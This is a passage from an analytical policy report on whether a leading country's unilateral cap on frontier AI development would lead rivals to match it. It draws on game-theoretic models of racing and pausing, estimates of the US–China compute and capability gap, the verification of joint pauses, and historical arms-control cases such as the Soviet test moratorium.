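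The 15 per cent figure is a judgment based on surveys of AI researchers, whose median estimate for human extinction is about 5 per cent. The model also assumes that both states consider catastrophe equally bad, that they choose once, and that the race ends when one of them wins.

### Does a race defeat itself?

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a state that believed the usual case for racing to build superintelligence would conclude that it shouldn't race. That case assumes that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are well informed and care above all about their survival. But a technology strong enough to defeat a nuclear power could also destroy the country that lost control of it. A rival that saw the technology coming might attack the project before it was finished. Even if the project succeeded,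 the few people in charge would have enormous power over their own country.

One paper concludes that the race is a "trust dilemma", in which neither state wants to race unless it expects the other to. In the paper's illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if neither races and 1 if both do. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

With these payoffs, a state does better to hold back if it thinks there is at least a one-in-nine chance that the other will too. A credible unilateral pause would then be enough, because the rival would get 10 by joining it and only 2 by racing. If racing alone were worth 12 instead of 2, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma, and the rival would respond to the same pause by racing.

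The argument depends on how good it is to be the only country racing. Katzke and Futerman put the value at 2 because they expect even a lone racer to face war, loss of control or the collapse of its political system. The danger of war would be lower for a rival if the other country had stopped racing, unless that country was prepared to use sabotage or force. A government that wanted to dominate others, not just survive, would also value winning more than they assume.

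In their own example, a state that cares only about survival still races. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 90 per cent chance of controlling a superintelligence if it builds one. If it doesn't, it thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build one, which it regards as no better than losing control. Building then carries a 10 per cent chance of the worst outcome and waiting a 20 per cent chance, so the United States builds.

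The same arithmetic applies to a rival watching the United States cap its own compute. A rival that also sees a 10 per cent risk in building superintelligence holds back only if it thinks the chance of the United States building it has fallen below 10 per cent. A strict and believable cap might lower the chance that far, but a loose one, or one that the next president could repeal, might not.

### How much is winning worth?

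Much of the disagreement over the rival's response is about the size of the winner's advantage. In the Roussel model, with a lead of 0.2 and a winner who takes everything, the follower joins the leader's pause if the cost of catastrophe, C, is at least 3.6. That threshold falls to 2.2 if the winner's advantage is 0.7, and if the advantage is 0.2, the follower joins whatever the cost. Doubling the uncertainty, σ, to 0.2 also lowers the threshold, from 3.6 to 1.6 when the winner takes everything.

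The lottery contest leads to the same answer, because the prize is the difference in value between finishing first and finishing second. If first place is worth 100 to the follower and second place 60, the follower is competing for 40, and its effort can never rise above 10, whatever the leader does.

Experts disagree about how large a military advantage a state would gain by reaching superintelligence first. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe fears that a superintelligence could find and destroy an enemy's submarines and mobile missiles, or build a perfect missile defence. The political scientist James Fearon, whom they cite, thinks countermeasures could defeat such efforts, and others expect espionage to erase any advantage quickly. Katzke and Futerman accept that if military capability improved gradually, other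 states could keep up and the first state to reach superintelligence would not gain a decisive advantage.

A large winner's advantage gives the follower more reason to race, because it makes second place worse. But if AI powerful enough to dominate other states is also more dangerous to its owner, a catastrophe would do more harm as the advantage grows, which gives the follower less reason to race. Advocates of racing emphasise the first effect and Katzke and Futerman the second, which helps explain why their conclusions differ so much. The Roussel model treats the winner's advantage (W) and the harm from catastrophe (C) as independent, so it can't show which would grow faster.

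### What does the rival believe about catastrophe?

A home government that caps its own firms presumably believes the danger is serious. Its rival may not, and the rival's response depends only on its own belief. If the home country puts C at 5 and the rival puts it at 1, the rival races against a paused leader at every lead in the table.

Beliefs about the probability of catastrophe matter as well. With a lead of 0.2 and a racing risk of 5 per cent instead of 15, the rival joins the pause only if C is at least 5.9. At a 30 per cent risk, the threshold is 1.8. (In the model, a riskier race is also a faster one, so these figures reflect both changes.)

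Roussel and colleagues argue that fear of losing control is growing and that a moratorium may therefore be closer to states' self-interest than people assume. They cite open letters by researchers, polls, new government safety institutes and the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023. Most of this evidence concerns Western experts, the American public, and the American and British governments. Little of it shows what China's leaders think, although China's response to an American cap matters more than any other country's.

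Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that democracies may care more than autocracies about avoiding disaster, because they take more care to limit casualties in war. In their model, a democracy that faces a less cautious autocracy lowers its safety in response. No one knows whether the same difference exists in AI policy. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, but they warn that states will struggle to measure each other's AI and may disagree about who is ahead.

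### Is second place safe?

A country that finishes second can still suffer from the winner's mistakes, as well as its own. The simplest models leave out the loser's mistakes because in them only the winner builds anything risky.

When Emery-Xu and colleagues modeled risk as depending on both states' safety, rather than only the winner's, both states became less careful. Suppose enmity is at its maximum and neither state knows how capable it is. If the loser's safety matters as much as the winner's, each state chooses half as much safety as it would if only the winner's mattered, unless it was already so cautious that full safety was more than worthwhile. Each state bears all the lost speed from its own caution but gets only part of the benefit. A leader that makes itself safe under a cap therefore removes only its own share of the danger.

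The risk of catastrophe can rise even if the rival does not react. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a follower that starts six months behind, develops at full speed whatever the leader does, and learns about safety half as fast. The leader is subject to two domestic rules, a ceiling on monthly risk and a delay before new models may help with research. These rules lower the probability that the leader causes a catastrophe but raise the overall probability of a catastrophe from either country. Both slow the leader mainly towards the end, when AI is most capable, which lets the follower catch up at the most dangerous stage. The follower's speed and its weaker safety research are assumptions, so the result is more a warning about the timing of restraint than a forecast.

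## How far can a leading country slow its firms before it loses the lead?

A leading country can probably slow its firms for longer than its measured lead without losing the lead, because a follower that copies the leader runs short of things to copy. How much longer depends on how heavily the follower relies on copying, which nobody has measured directly.

### The claim that a cap gives away leadership

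In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He thinks that even an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk of a serious failure. But he also writes, in a passage quoted by Zilan Qian of the research organisation GovAI, that democracies acting alone can slow down only by as much as US companies lead. If they slow down more than that, "(unpaced) CCP-associated projects will pull ahead" (projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party).

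The claim is strongest if AI soon does most AI research, a shift Amodei believes has begun. A few months could then separate very different levels of capability. In Gan's 18-month takeoff period, about 70 per cent of the gain in capability comes in the last six months. A country that lost six months near the end would face a rival with far better AI, which would also speed up the rival's research.

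The Trump administration rejects any slowdown. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, cites Trump's argument that the United States can't afford to lose its lead. He has called safety warnings a "sick conspiracy", according to Mint's *‘Trump, Xi Too Consumed To Save The World From AI’*. Homeland Security News Wire's *The AI Race Isn’t Real* reports Vice President Vance's warning that a pause could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." and Defense Secretary Hegseth's statement that moving too slowly was riskier than imperfect alignment between humans and AI. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, put the lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts", according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sides with Trump and opposes even Amodei's more limited proposal.

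Others would first widen the lead. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, want to extend the American lead to gain time for managing risks, though they aren't certain that the benefits of slowing down would outweigh the drawbacks. According to GZERO Media's *The high-stakes race to control AI, with Ben Buchanan*, Buchanan, a former White House adviser, would also build a lead and then use it to put safety first. Anthropic argued in May 2026 that democracies already have a substantial lead in compute and mainly need to avoid squandering it.

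Qian objects that nobody says how large a lead would be enough. People in Washington told Qian that stricter export controls would make them more comfortable with slowing down, but none had a clear answer to how far ahead the United States would need to be. Qian thinks they also worry about Chinese strengths that would matter little during a slowdown. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but it lacks the advanced chips to turn that power into useful compute. The objection about the size of the lead applies to a strict cap as well as a light rule. It doesn't show that any particular cap is safe, but nobody can show that a cap is unsafe without saying how large a lead is needed.

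### How large is the lead?

Chinese models trail American ones by about seven months on average, according to a figure from the research group Epoch AI cited in ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* (December 2026). Epoch compares public release dates, so ChinaTalk adds about two months because American companies often hold back their best models while Chinese companies tend to rush theirs out. 80,000 Hours, also in December, gives a gap of six and a half months across dozens of tests.

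The gap looks much smaller when measured by test scores. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9 to 2 per cent in 13 months. But this doesn't show how many months apart the systems are, because two models can score almost the same on an easy test even if one came out half a year earlier.

Estimates of the compute gap vary more. ChinaTalk cites an estimate from the Institute for Progress, the think tank where Fist and Khan work, that the top American labs have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones. This includes the compute that Chinese labs rent abroad, which a US rule of November 2026 targets. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that the US has about 9 times as much compute as China, but that a leading American lab has only about 3.5 times as much as its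 Chinese counterpart. The ratio between single labs, the smallest of the three, is probably the most relevant to a cap on each developer.

The Institute for Progress estimates that a 16-to-1 compute advantage should give a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation lets China recover about half of it. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling adds a little over three months. If that holds throughout the range, a cap that halved American compute would shorten the 13-month lead by about three months, and a cap that cut it to a quarter would shorten the lead by about six and a half. This is roughly why ChinaTalk concludes that limits on compute would use up a good part of the lead but probably not all of it.

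Light safety rules would slow a leading country far less than a strict compute cap. In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (2025), Scott Alexander estimates that rules on disclosure, testing and auditing would add 1 or 2 per cent to the cost of training. He puts the American advantage in compute at tenfold and considers it worth a lead of one to two years. A 2 per cent increase in cost would reduce the advantage to about 9.8-fold, which by the same reckoning would shorten the lead by three to six days. His argument doesn't extend to a strict cap, because cutting American compute by nine-tenths would eliminate the lead.

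Parrack thinks limits on research compute might not slow development much overall, because haste also causes delays. OpenAI has already lost weeks or months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release. A cap would avoid similar delays only if slower development prevented such failures.

### How soon would a rival reach a frozen cap?

The estimates so far assume that American compute falls to some fraction of its uncapped level and then keeps growing. A frozen cap stays at a fixed number of operations. If the cap is n times the rival's largest training run, and the rival's runs grow by a factor of g each year, the rival reaches the cap after

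12 × ln(n)/ln(g) months

where ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose the rival's largest run is a tenth of the cap. It reaches the cap in about 17 months if its runs grow fivefold a year, and in about 30 months if they grow 2.5-fold.

| Cap as a multiple of the rival's largest run | Fivefold growth a year | 2.5-fold growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 9 months | 16 months |
| 10 | 17 months | 30 months |
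| 16 | 21 months | 36 months |

Both growth rates are plausible for China. Chan reports that Chinese foundries aim to raise their output of advanced chips from 20,000 to 100,000 wafers a year within one or two years, or growth of 2.2-fold to fivefold a year. The rival could also spend more once the leader is capped, which would make the dates earlier.

A low cap gives the leading country almost no time before rivals can catch up. The Sanders–Casar bill would stop training at 10²⁵ operations. If Chinese chips ran at half the speed of the typical chip described earlier, 100,000 of them would finish a run of that size in under six days. Chan says Huawei expects to make 750,000 of its latest AI chips in 2026.

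The calculation leaves out algorithms. Suppose better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by two-thirds each year, and the rival's algorithms are six months behind. The rival then needs a training run about 1.7 times the size of the cap to match the home country's best model. At fivefold annual growth, it reaches that size in 21 months instead of 17. Catching up takes 17 months if the rival copies new algorithms immediately, and less if its own are better.

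It also leaves out deployment, the use of finished models. A rival whose best model is just as good may still have far fewer chips to run it on. Suppose the United States has 9 units of compute and China has 1, and each spends half a unit on research. The United States then has 8.5 units left for deployment and China has 0.5, which is the 17-to-1 advantage Parrack describes. The advantage would be smaller if several American labs each had to match China's research. A cap on all compute, including what firms use to serve customers, would also reduce it.

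### Why catching up takes longer than the lead

Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* is the most detailed model of a leader that stops while its rival continues. In the model, the follower progresses in two ways. It does its own research, and it also learns from the leader's published, copied or leaked work, which Gan calls diffusion. The further behind the follower is, the more it can learn this way. If G is the gap in capability, a the follower's own monthly progress and δ the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, the follower's speed is

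a + δG

Suppose the gap is 100 units, the follower's own research adds 3.4 units a month, and diffusion closes 13.3 per cent of the remaining gap a month. The follower initially advances 16.7 units a month, so at that speed it is six months behind. If the leader halts, the follower slows as the gap shrinks, because less is left to copy. After six months it still has 31 units to go, and it draws level after 12 months, by which time it is advancing only 3.4 units a month. In general, catching up with a halted leader takes ln(1 + δG/a)/δ months, where G is the initial gap, a is the monthly progress from the follower's own research, and δ is the share of the remaining gap that diffusion closes each month.

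Gan takes both the six-month lead and the 12 months as assumptions from the AI Futures Project, then calculates how much copying would make them consistent. In the full model, where compute grows and better AI speeds up research, copying initially accounts for 81 per cent of the follower's progress. The follower's own research is so slow that it would need only 1.7 per cent of the leader's compute.

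A follower that relies less on diffusion catches up sooner. If diffusion accounts for 41 per cent of its initial progress, it needs 7.6 months; with no diffusion, it needs six months. If it also has as much compute as the leader, it needs 4.4 months. That is less than its six-month lag because it repeats the leader's last six months of work with more compute than the leader had at the time.

The evidence on how much China copies is mixed. ChinaTalk suspects that all forms of copying together are worth more than the six and a half months attributed to distillation. Besides distillation, Chinese labs can use methods that American labs have already proved, and can buy training data more cheaply once it is a few months old. Chan thinks distillation doesn't fully explain Chinese progress, because it can improve models only so much and Chinese labs have made advances of their own, especially in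 efficiency. If Chan is closer to the truth, 12 months overestimates how long the United States could stop.

Measures against copying would give the leader more time. Halving the rate of diffusion lengthens the catch-up time in Gan's model from 12 to 14.9 months. Slowing the follower's own research by a quarter, as export controls might, lengthens it to 13.5 months. ChinaTalk reports that, according to Anthropic, early evidence suggests its new safeguards have cut the data that distillers can harvest by 90 to 99 per cent. The company expects attackers to find ways around them.

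### Slowing down without stopping

A cap is more likely to slow the leader than to stop it. In the example with a gap of 100 units, suppose the leader advances at half its former speed, or 8.3 units a month. The gap then shrinks towards 37 units, where the follower also gains 8.3 units a month from its own research and diffusion combined. The leader keeps its lead, but if it later had to stop, the follower would catch up in about seven months instead of 12. The follower overtakes only if the leader advances more slowly than 3.4 units a month.

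In the full model, the leader stays ahead if it puts at least 0.86 per cent of its growing compute into capability research, compared with 50 per cent at full speed. The best common rule for three domestic labs when there is no foreign rival allows only 0.06 per cent. If the leader followed that rule, the follower would overtake it after about 13.6 months.

Gan limits the share of compute that goes to research, not the amount, but the same equations can be used to calculate the effect of freezing the amount. If the leader's research compute stays at its initial full-speed level instead of growing eightfold in 18 months, the leader finishes in about 32 months. It stays ahead throughout, because at equal capability its research remains faster than the follower's until month 35. If its research compute is frozen at a quarter of the initial level, the leader needs about 63 months and loses to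 the follower, which finishes within 49 months even without copying.

A leading country could therefore nearly double the length of the takeoff period with a generous frozen cap and still keep its lead, but it would lose the lead with a cap four times stricter. These results depend on Gan's baseline assumption that the follower's own research is weak. A follower with more compute would catch up even if the leader's cap were looser.

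### When slowing the leader makes the world less safe

Gan calculates the total probability of catastrophe under several domestic rules while the follower races. For the main results, Gan assumes that the danger ends for both countries when one of them completes the takeoff period, for example because the winner then takes defensive action. The last column shows the results without this assumption.

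| Rule in the leading country | Total probability of catastrophe | Caused by leader | Caused by follower | Total if both countries finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (both race) | 80% | 67% | 13% | 99% |
| 12-month halt, with research compute moved to safety | 29% | 19% | 10% | 94% |
| 5% of compute on research, 25% on safety | 41% | 11% | 31% | 86% |
| 0.85% on research, 5% on safety | 72% | 13% | 59% | 72% |
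| Ceiling on monthly risk | 97% | 49% | 47% | 99% |
| Delay before new models help with research | 87% | 51% | 36% | 97% |

Without a foreign rival, the risk ceiling would lower the leader's own probability of catastrophe from 75 to 65 per cent, and the delay would lower it to 68 per cent. Both rules raise the total probability of catastrophe when there is a rival, because they slow the leader mainly near the end.

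A frozen compute cap has some of the same weakness. Using 5 per cent of compute for research stretches the takeoff to 33 months, the last four of them in the upper half of the capability range. Freezing research compute at its initial level stretches it to a similar 32 months, but nearly eight of them are in the upper half. A frozen cap restricts firms more over time, because their compute would otherwise have kept growing, so more of the delay comes late. A cap that started low and rose on a schedule would put more of the delay early.

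The 12-month halt looks best in the table, but most of its benefit depends on the assumption that the first country to finish ends the danger from the other. Without that assumption, the halt reduces the total probability only from 99 to 94 per cent. The 75 per cent risk at full speed and the follower's slower safety research are also assumptions. If the takeoff period lasts 36 months at full speed instead of 18, the best time for a halt is around month 15, and the total is 49 per cent instead of 29.

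### Time to answer a secret advance

Gan also asks how long two countries could maintain a joint pause. Both stop capability research, so the gap between them stays the same, but their data centres keep growing. A follower that secretly resumes research therefore catches up faster if the pause has lasted longer. In the baseline, catching up takes 12 months if the follower resumes at the start of the pause, 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two. If the follower has as much compute as the leader, it takes 4.4 months at the start and 1.2 months after two years.

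A fixed inspection standard can become too slow as the lead shrinks during a pause. If inspectors take ten months to discover cheating, the leader can respond in time at the start of the pause, but a year later the follower would overtake it before they found anything. A government that capped its own firms and promised to lift the cap if a rival came close would have a similar problem, since its firms would need time to restart.

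Gan uses a simple game to work out how much inspection would be enough. Each country gets 2.5 if both keep to the pause, 3.2 if it cheats successfully and 1 if both race. A cheat who is caught in time also gets 1, because the other country restarts. If inspectors make m discoveries a month on average and have w months to act, the chance that they miss the cheating is e^(−mw). Cheating doesn't pay if

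3.2 × e^(−mw) + 1 × (1 − e^(−mw)) ≤ 2.5

The inspectors therefore need at least a 32 per cent chance of catching it. One discovery every 31 months on average is enough if they have 12 months to respond, but they need one every 15 months if they have 5.7 months.

Inspections cost each country 27 times m, and neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains from the agreement. This limits how frequent inspections can be, so the agreement works only while the countries have at least 6.9 months to respond. In the baseline, this holds until month 18.9. Halving the cost of inspections moves that date to month 31.8, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. If both countries also commit to the same safety research, the pause becomes more valuable to them and the date moves to month 25.5. A one-month delay in restarting brings it forward to month 14.8.

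The shrinking response time follows from the growth of compute, but the dates depend on payoffs and costs that Gan chose without evidence. The game also assumes a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe if both countries race, half the takeoff model's figure. At the higher risk, the leader would at first rather let the follower cheat than restart the race, so its threat to do so wouldn't deter cheating. Enough safety research during the pause makes the threat credible, but cooperation then works only between months 6.1 and 10.4.

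### What would the country lose with the lead?

A leading country can be overtaken and still win the race. In Gan's baseline, a leader that stops for 36 months loses the lead after 12 but finishes first, in month 39.6. Once the follower is ahead, it has nobody to copy, and its own research is only 13 per cent as fast as the leader's at the same capability. The leader also restarts with three years of accumulated compute. Losing the lead temporarily matters only if the follower can use its advantage in the meantime, for example in a military attack.

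This result holds only if the capped country keeps buying chips. A limit on research compute allows that, since firms can use the chips to serve customers until the cap is lifted and then switch them to research. A cap on the country's total compute would prevent it from building up this reserve.

Compute may matter more than having the best model. Parrack estimates that 3.5 times the compute makes a lab's research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability, which is close to the square-root relationship in Gan's model. An American lab with 3.5 times its Chinese counterpart's compute could therefore use about 29 per cent of that compute and still match the Chinese lab's research speed, if their models were equally capable. But China might pool its compute while American labs remained separate. If five American labs equally shared nine times China's total compute, each would have only 1.8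 times as much as the pooled Chinese project and would do research about a third faster. These comparisons also leave out diffusion, which helps the follower keep up with less compute.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks which capabilities it should lead in, by how much and for how long. A small advantage in models doesn't automatically become military dominance, which also depends on factories, energy and alliances. Chan's account of Beijing's priorities supports this point.

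Abiri argues that a lead provides little security because AI capabilities spread quickly. In Abiri's view, countries that drop safety rules to stay ahead get a brief advantage and lasting dangers, such as easier access to biological weapons. This argument supports safety regulation, which Abiri thinks often helps innovation, but it doesn't show that a country would give up little by adopting a strict compute cap. If leads disappear within months, a country gives up less by slowing down, but it also has less time before a rival passes it.

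A lead is also worth less if a rival can steal it. Parrack warns that China could erase much or all of the American lead overnight by stealing a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work. He also warns that the labs aren't on track to protect their weights from a hostile state. A slowdown would give the labs time to improve their security, although a thief could still take the models they already have.

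## Will other states adopt matching limits?

A rival state is unlikely to match a cap just because the leading country adopted one. It is more likely to do so if it can verify that the cap is real, expects the leading country to drop the cap unless others join, and already has its own reasons to slow down. In arms control, countries have several times limited their own weapons first, with mixed results, and in the clearest success both sides gave up weapons they no longer much wanted.

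### Reciprocity

The best responses described earlier don't account for future years. Suppose instead that the home country and its rival choose every year whether to race or hold back. A year in which both hold back is worth 3 to each, and a year in which both race is worth 1 to each. If only one races, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. In a single year, each does better by racing, whatever the other does.

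Over many years, the home country can make its restraint conditional. It holds back as long as the rival does, and races for good once it sees the rival racing. Let w be the weight the rival puts on next year's payoff compared with this year's. Holding back gives it 3 every year, while racing gives it 5 once and 1 a year from then on. It therefore holds back if

3 ≥ 5(1 − w) + w

which requires w to be at least one half. If the home country takes k years to notice the racing, the condition becomes w^k ≥ ½. A rival with a w of 0.9 then holds back if the home country would notice within six years. With a w of 0.8, it holds back only if the home country would notice within three.

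The weight w also depends on how likely the rival thinks it is that neither side will have won by next year. If the rival values next year at 0.9 times this year but thinks there is an even chance that one side will have won by then, w falls to 0.45, and even a one-year delay in noticing is too long for reciprocity to work. Reciprocity is therefore weakest when AI progress is fastest, which is also when a government is most likely to want a cap.

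An unconditional cap gives the rival no such reason to join. If the home country holds back whatever the rival does, the rival gets 5 a year by racing and 3 by matching. The training pause in the Sanders–Casar bill has this weakness, since its length wouldn't depend on what China did.

### Small steps announced in advance

In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way for countries that distrust each other to start exchanging concessions. He called it "graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction", or GRIT. One side announces a small concession and a date for it, explains that it is part of a wider plan, and invites the other side to respond without demanding a particular answer. It then makes the concession on time and continues with others for a while even if the other side does not reciprocate. It makes larger concessions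 if the rival reciprocates and stops if the rival exploits them.

In Osgood's strategy of unilateral concessions, each step has to be easy to verify and too small to endanger the country that takes it. The country has to keep making concessions because a suspicious rival will probably dismiss the first one as a trick. A strict cap on all frontier training would be too large a step, whereas a modest cut in the planned growth of compute would fit the strategy better.

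President Kennedy announced a similar unilateral limit in June 1963, saying that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states didn't either. Eight weeks later, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning such tests. Kennedy's announcement was not the only cause, however, because negotiators had been working on a test ban since 1958 and both superpowers had just finished large test series.

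### What a rival can infer about intentions

A rival state may race because it fears what the home country would do with a lead in AI. A cap that requires a sacrifice from the home country can reduce that fear if a country that wanted to dominate others would be unlikely to adopt it.

Suppose China thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the United States wants only safety, and a 70 per cent chance that it wants dominance. A safety-seeking United States would adopt a strict cap with 80 per cent probability, and a dominance-seeking one with 10 per cent. After seeing the cap, China should put the chance that the United States wants only safety at

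(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 77 per cent

If the cap were so loose that a country seeking dominance would have a 60 per cent chance of adopting it, the figure would rise only to 36 per cent. So the caps that least weaken the home country's position abroad are also the least reassuring.

Other policies can obscure the signal a cap sends. If the United States capped its own firms while tightening controls on chips for China, Chinese officials could reasonably suspect that it was trying to preserve its lead. The cap might still persuade them that American experts consider the technology dangerous, which may matter as much as their view of American intentions.

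### Politics in the rival state

A cap can also change the debate inside the rival government. Officials who want to race can no longer say that the other side is racing as fast as it can, and those who favour restraint have an example to point to. This works only if some people there already favour restraint and have some influence over policy.

The Soviet test moratorium of 1985–87 had such an effect in Washington. In August 1986, the US House of Representatives voted to stop nearly all American nuclear tests for a year if the Soviet Union also abstained. The Reagan administration opposed the measure, its supporters dropped it that October, shortly before a US–Soviet summit, and American policy did not change. Outsiders see far less of any similar debate in Beijing, so this mechanism is the hardest to assess for China.

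### When would two tied firms pause?

Two papers from 2026 analyze when rivals that can observe each other would restrain themselves. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two unregulated, profit-seeking firms. Each chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing) and can change it at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. A disaster is possible only if at least one firm's AI gets ahead of safety research. It would end both firms' profits, and the risk may grow as the gap widens.

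A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. If both firms race instead of keeping pace with safety research, each gains (1 − g)(α − β) in profit growth, and they race if the danger is lower than this. But a firm that expects its rival to race gives up (1 − g)α by slowing down, because the rival's progress hurts it either way. When the danger is between these two levels, each firm does what it expects its rival to do. Above (1 − g)α, mutual racing is no longer stable, because a firm does better to slow down for a while even if its rival doesn't.

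If α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, the middle range runs from 0.5 to 1. At a danger of 0.9, measured against its starting profit, each firm gets 0.40 if both pace and 0.34 if both race. Both firms would prefer to pace together, but neither can make that happen if the other is determined to race.

Tied firms race when their AI is behind safety research, and advance at the same speed as the research once they are level with it. If they are slightly ahead, they pause until the research catches up. If they are far ahead, they race, because waiting would mean giving up too much growth while still being exposed to the danger. In the same example, with a constant danger of 0.9 and a discount rate of 3, they pause only if safety research could catch up within about an eighth of the time a racing firm needs to add one unit of capability. If a cap comes late, there may therefore be no one willing to match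 it.

In this pacing equilibrium, the follower always races until it catches up with the leader. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which the leader slows to the speed of safety research, and the follower matches this restraint only after it has caught up. Both then keep to the safe pace for good. If the follower instead kept racing after it caught up, the leader would have done slightly better to race from the beginning.

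They also consider firms that keep new capabilities secret until they deploy them. A firm that secretly races can then build a lead before its rival has any reason to react. With the numbers above, the longest lag at which joint pacing can survive depends heavily on the danger:

| Danger | Longest lag that allows joint pacing |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | None; pacing fails at any lag |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
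| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | Any lag |

A lag of 1 is the time a racing firm needs to add one unit of capability. The threat of a return to mutual racing deters firms from racing in secret. When the danger is 1 or more, they no longer need that threat, because each prefers the safe pace even if the other cheats. When the danger is 0.6, a short period of secrecy is enough to end their restraint.

### How much restraint does one firm's stop bring?

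In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a firm that stops can never restart. The danger comes from pushing the technology forward, so it ends once both firms have stopped. Fudenberg and Koh show that if each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond the point where further progress would no longer be worth the risk even to a firm whose rival stood still.

One of their examples gives a formula for this point. Suppose each unit of progress raises the value of the technology at rate u, and a technical lead shifts market share with strength s. The danger starts at h and grows at rate k. Two level firms stop at the first t for which

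h × e^(kt) ≥ u + s/2

With u = 0.3, s = 1, h = 0.2 and k = 0.4, both stop at 3.5. If they didn't compete for market share (s = 0), they would stop at 1.0.

The same equations give the rival's answer if a law makes one firm stop early.

| Capped firm stops at | Rival stops at | Rival's final lead |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 3.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 3.3 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 2.8 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 1.3 |

The rival stops earlier, because a firm that is ahead gains less market share from each further step. But the rival gives up only about half as much progress as the capped firm. With these numbers, neither firm would choose to stop before 3.5 if it expected the other to respond this way.

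The outcome can be much worse if firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped. A firm that stops then loses ground while its rival keeps advancing, and the danger continues. If the average delay is long enough, both firms may race forever, which makes disaster certain. With shorter delays, they always stop eventually, but each would prefer the other to stop first.

The outcome also depends on trust when each firm suspects that the other might be a fanatic who will never stop. Fudenberg and Koh find that with little trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With moderate trust, the firms may either stop at once or race to disaster. With high trust, two rational firms almost never race forever. Faster news doesn't always help, because it makes each firm more willing to wait for proof that the other has stopped. At moderate trust, better monitoring can therefore eliminate an equilibrium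 in which both stop at once, although a further improvement restores it.

### From firms to states

Both papers mention only in a footnote that their results might apply to the United States and China. The idea of a shared disaster applies well to the two countries, since a loss of control could harm both wherever it began. The value of seeing what the other side is doing also applies well.

The models assume that firms start from equal positions, which fits states poorly. The United States has a lead, and opponents of a cap fear that a rival would race until it caught up. To get matching restraint while keeping that lead, an American government would need a condition these models don't include, such as a rival that doesn't much mind being second.

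China would also learn about American restraint sooner than the United States would learn about Chinese restraint. The American cap would be a public law, and journalists, courts and competitors would watch how firms complied. A Chinese limit could rest on unpublished instructions to a few companies. The models, however, assume that each side can observe the other equally well.

States may also lose more than firms when a rival advances, because they fear coercion as well as lost sales. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, this corresponds to a β close to α. Joint pacing then becomes possible at much lower levels of danger, since racing together brings almost no net gain. But mutual racing remains just as stable, because its cutoff, (1 − g)α, doesn't depend on β. The problem between states would then be more about expectations than incentives, and a credible first step would be worth more.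 This analysis assumes that both governments agree on how dangerous the technology is, which they may not.

### Four cases of unilateral restraint

On 25 November 1969, President Nixon renounced biological weapons, and the United States had destroyed its stocks by 1973. He gave up little that the armed forces valued, since biological weapons were slow and unpredictable and the military could retaliate with nuclear weapons. In 1971 the Soviet Union dropped its demand that any ban also cover chemical weapons, and in April 1972 it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspections. But it secretly expanded its own programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. A leak of anthrax from a military site in Sverdlovsk killed more than 60 people in 1979, but Moscow didn't admit to the programme until 1992. Ken Alibek, a former senior manager of the programme, later wrote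 that he and his colleagues never believed Nixon's announcement and assumed that the Americans had hidden their work better.

Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests on 6 August 1985 and invited the United States to do the same. He extended the moratorium several times, and in 1986 he let American scientists set up seismometers near the main Soviet test site. The Reagan administration replied that it needed tests to keep its weapons reliable and to develop new ones, and it carried out more than 20 before the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987. The two countries matched each other's restraint only after the Cold War, when Gorbachev announced a second moratorium in October 1991 and Congress imposed one on American tests in 1992. By then their governments and circumstances had changed so much that the first moratorium probably explains little about the later ones.

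On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and remove tactical ones from its surface ships and attack submarines. Soviet President Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later. The two countries withdrew thousands of warheads without a treaty or inspections, though American officials later accused Russia of not keeping all its promises. Each side had strong reasons to act even if the other had not. The Warsaw Pact had dissolved, which left many of these weapons without a purpose, and a failed coup in Moscow that August had raised fears about who controlled the Soviet weapons.

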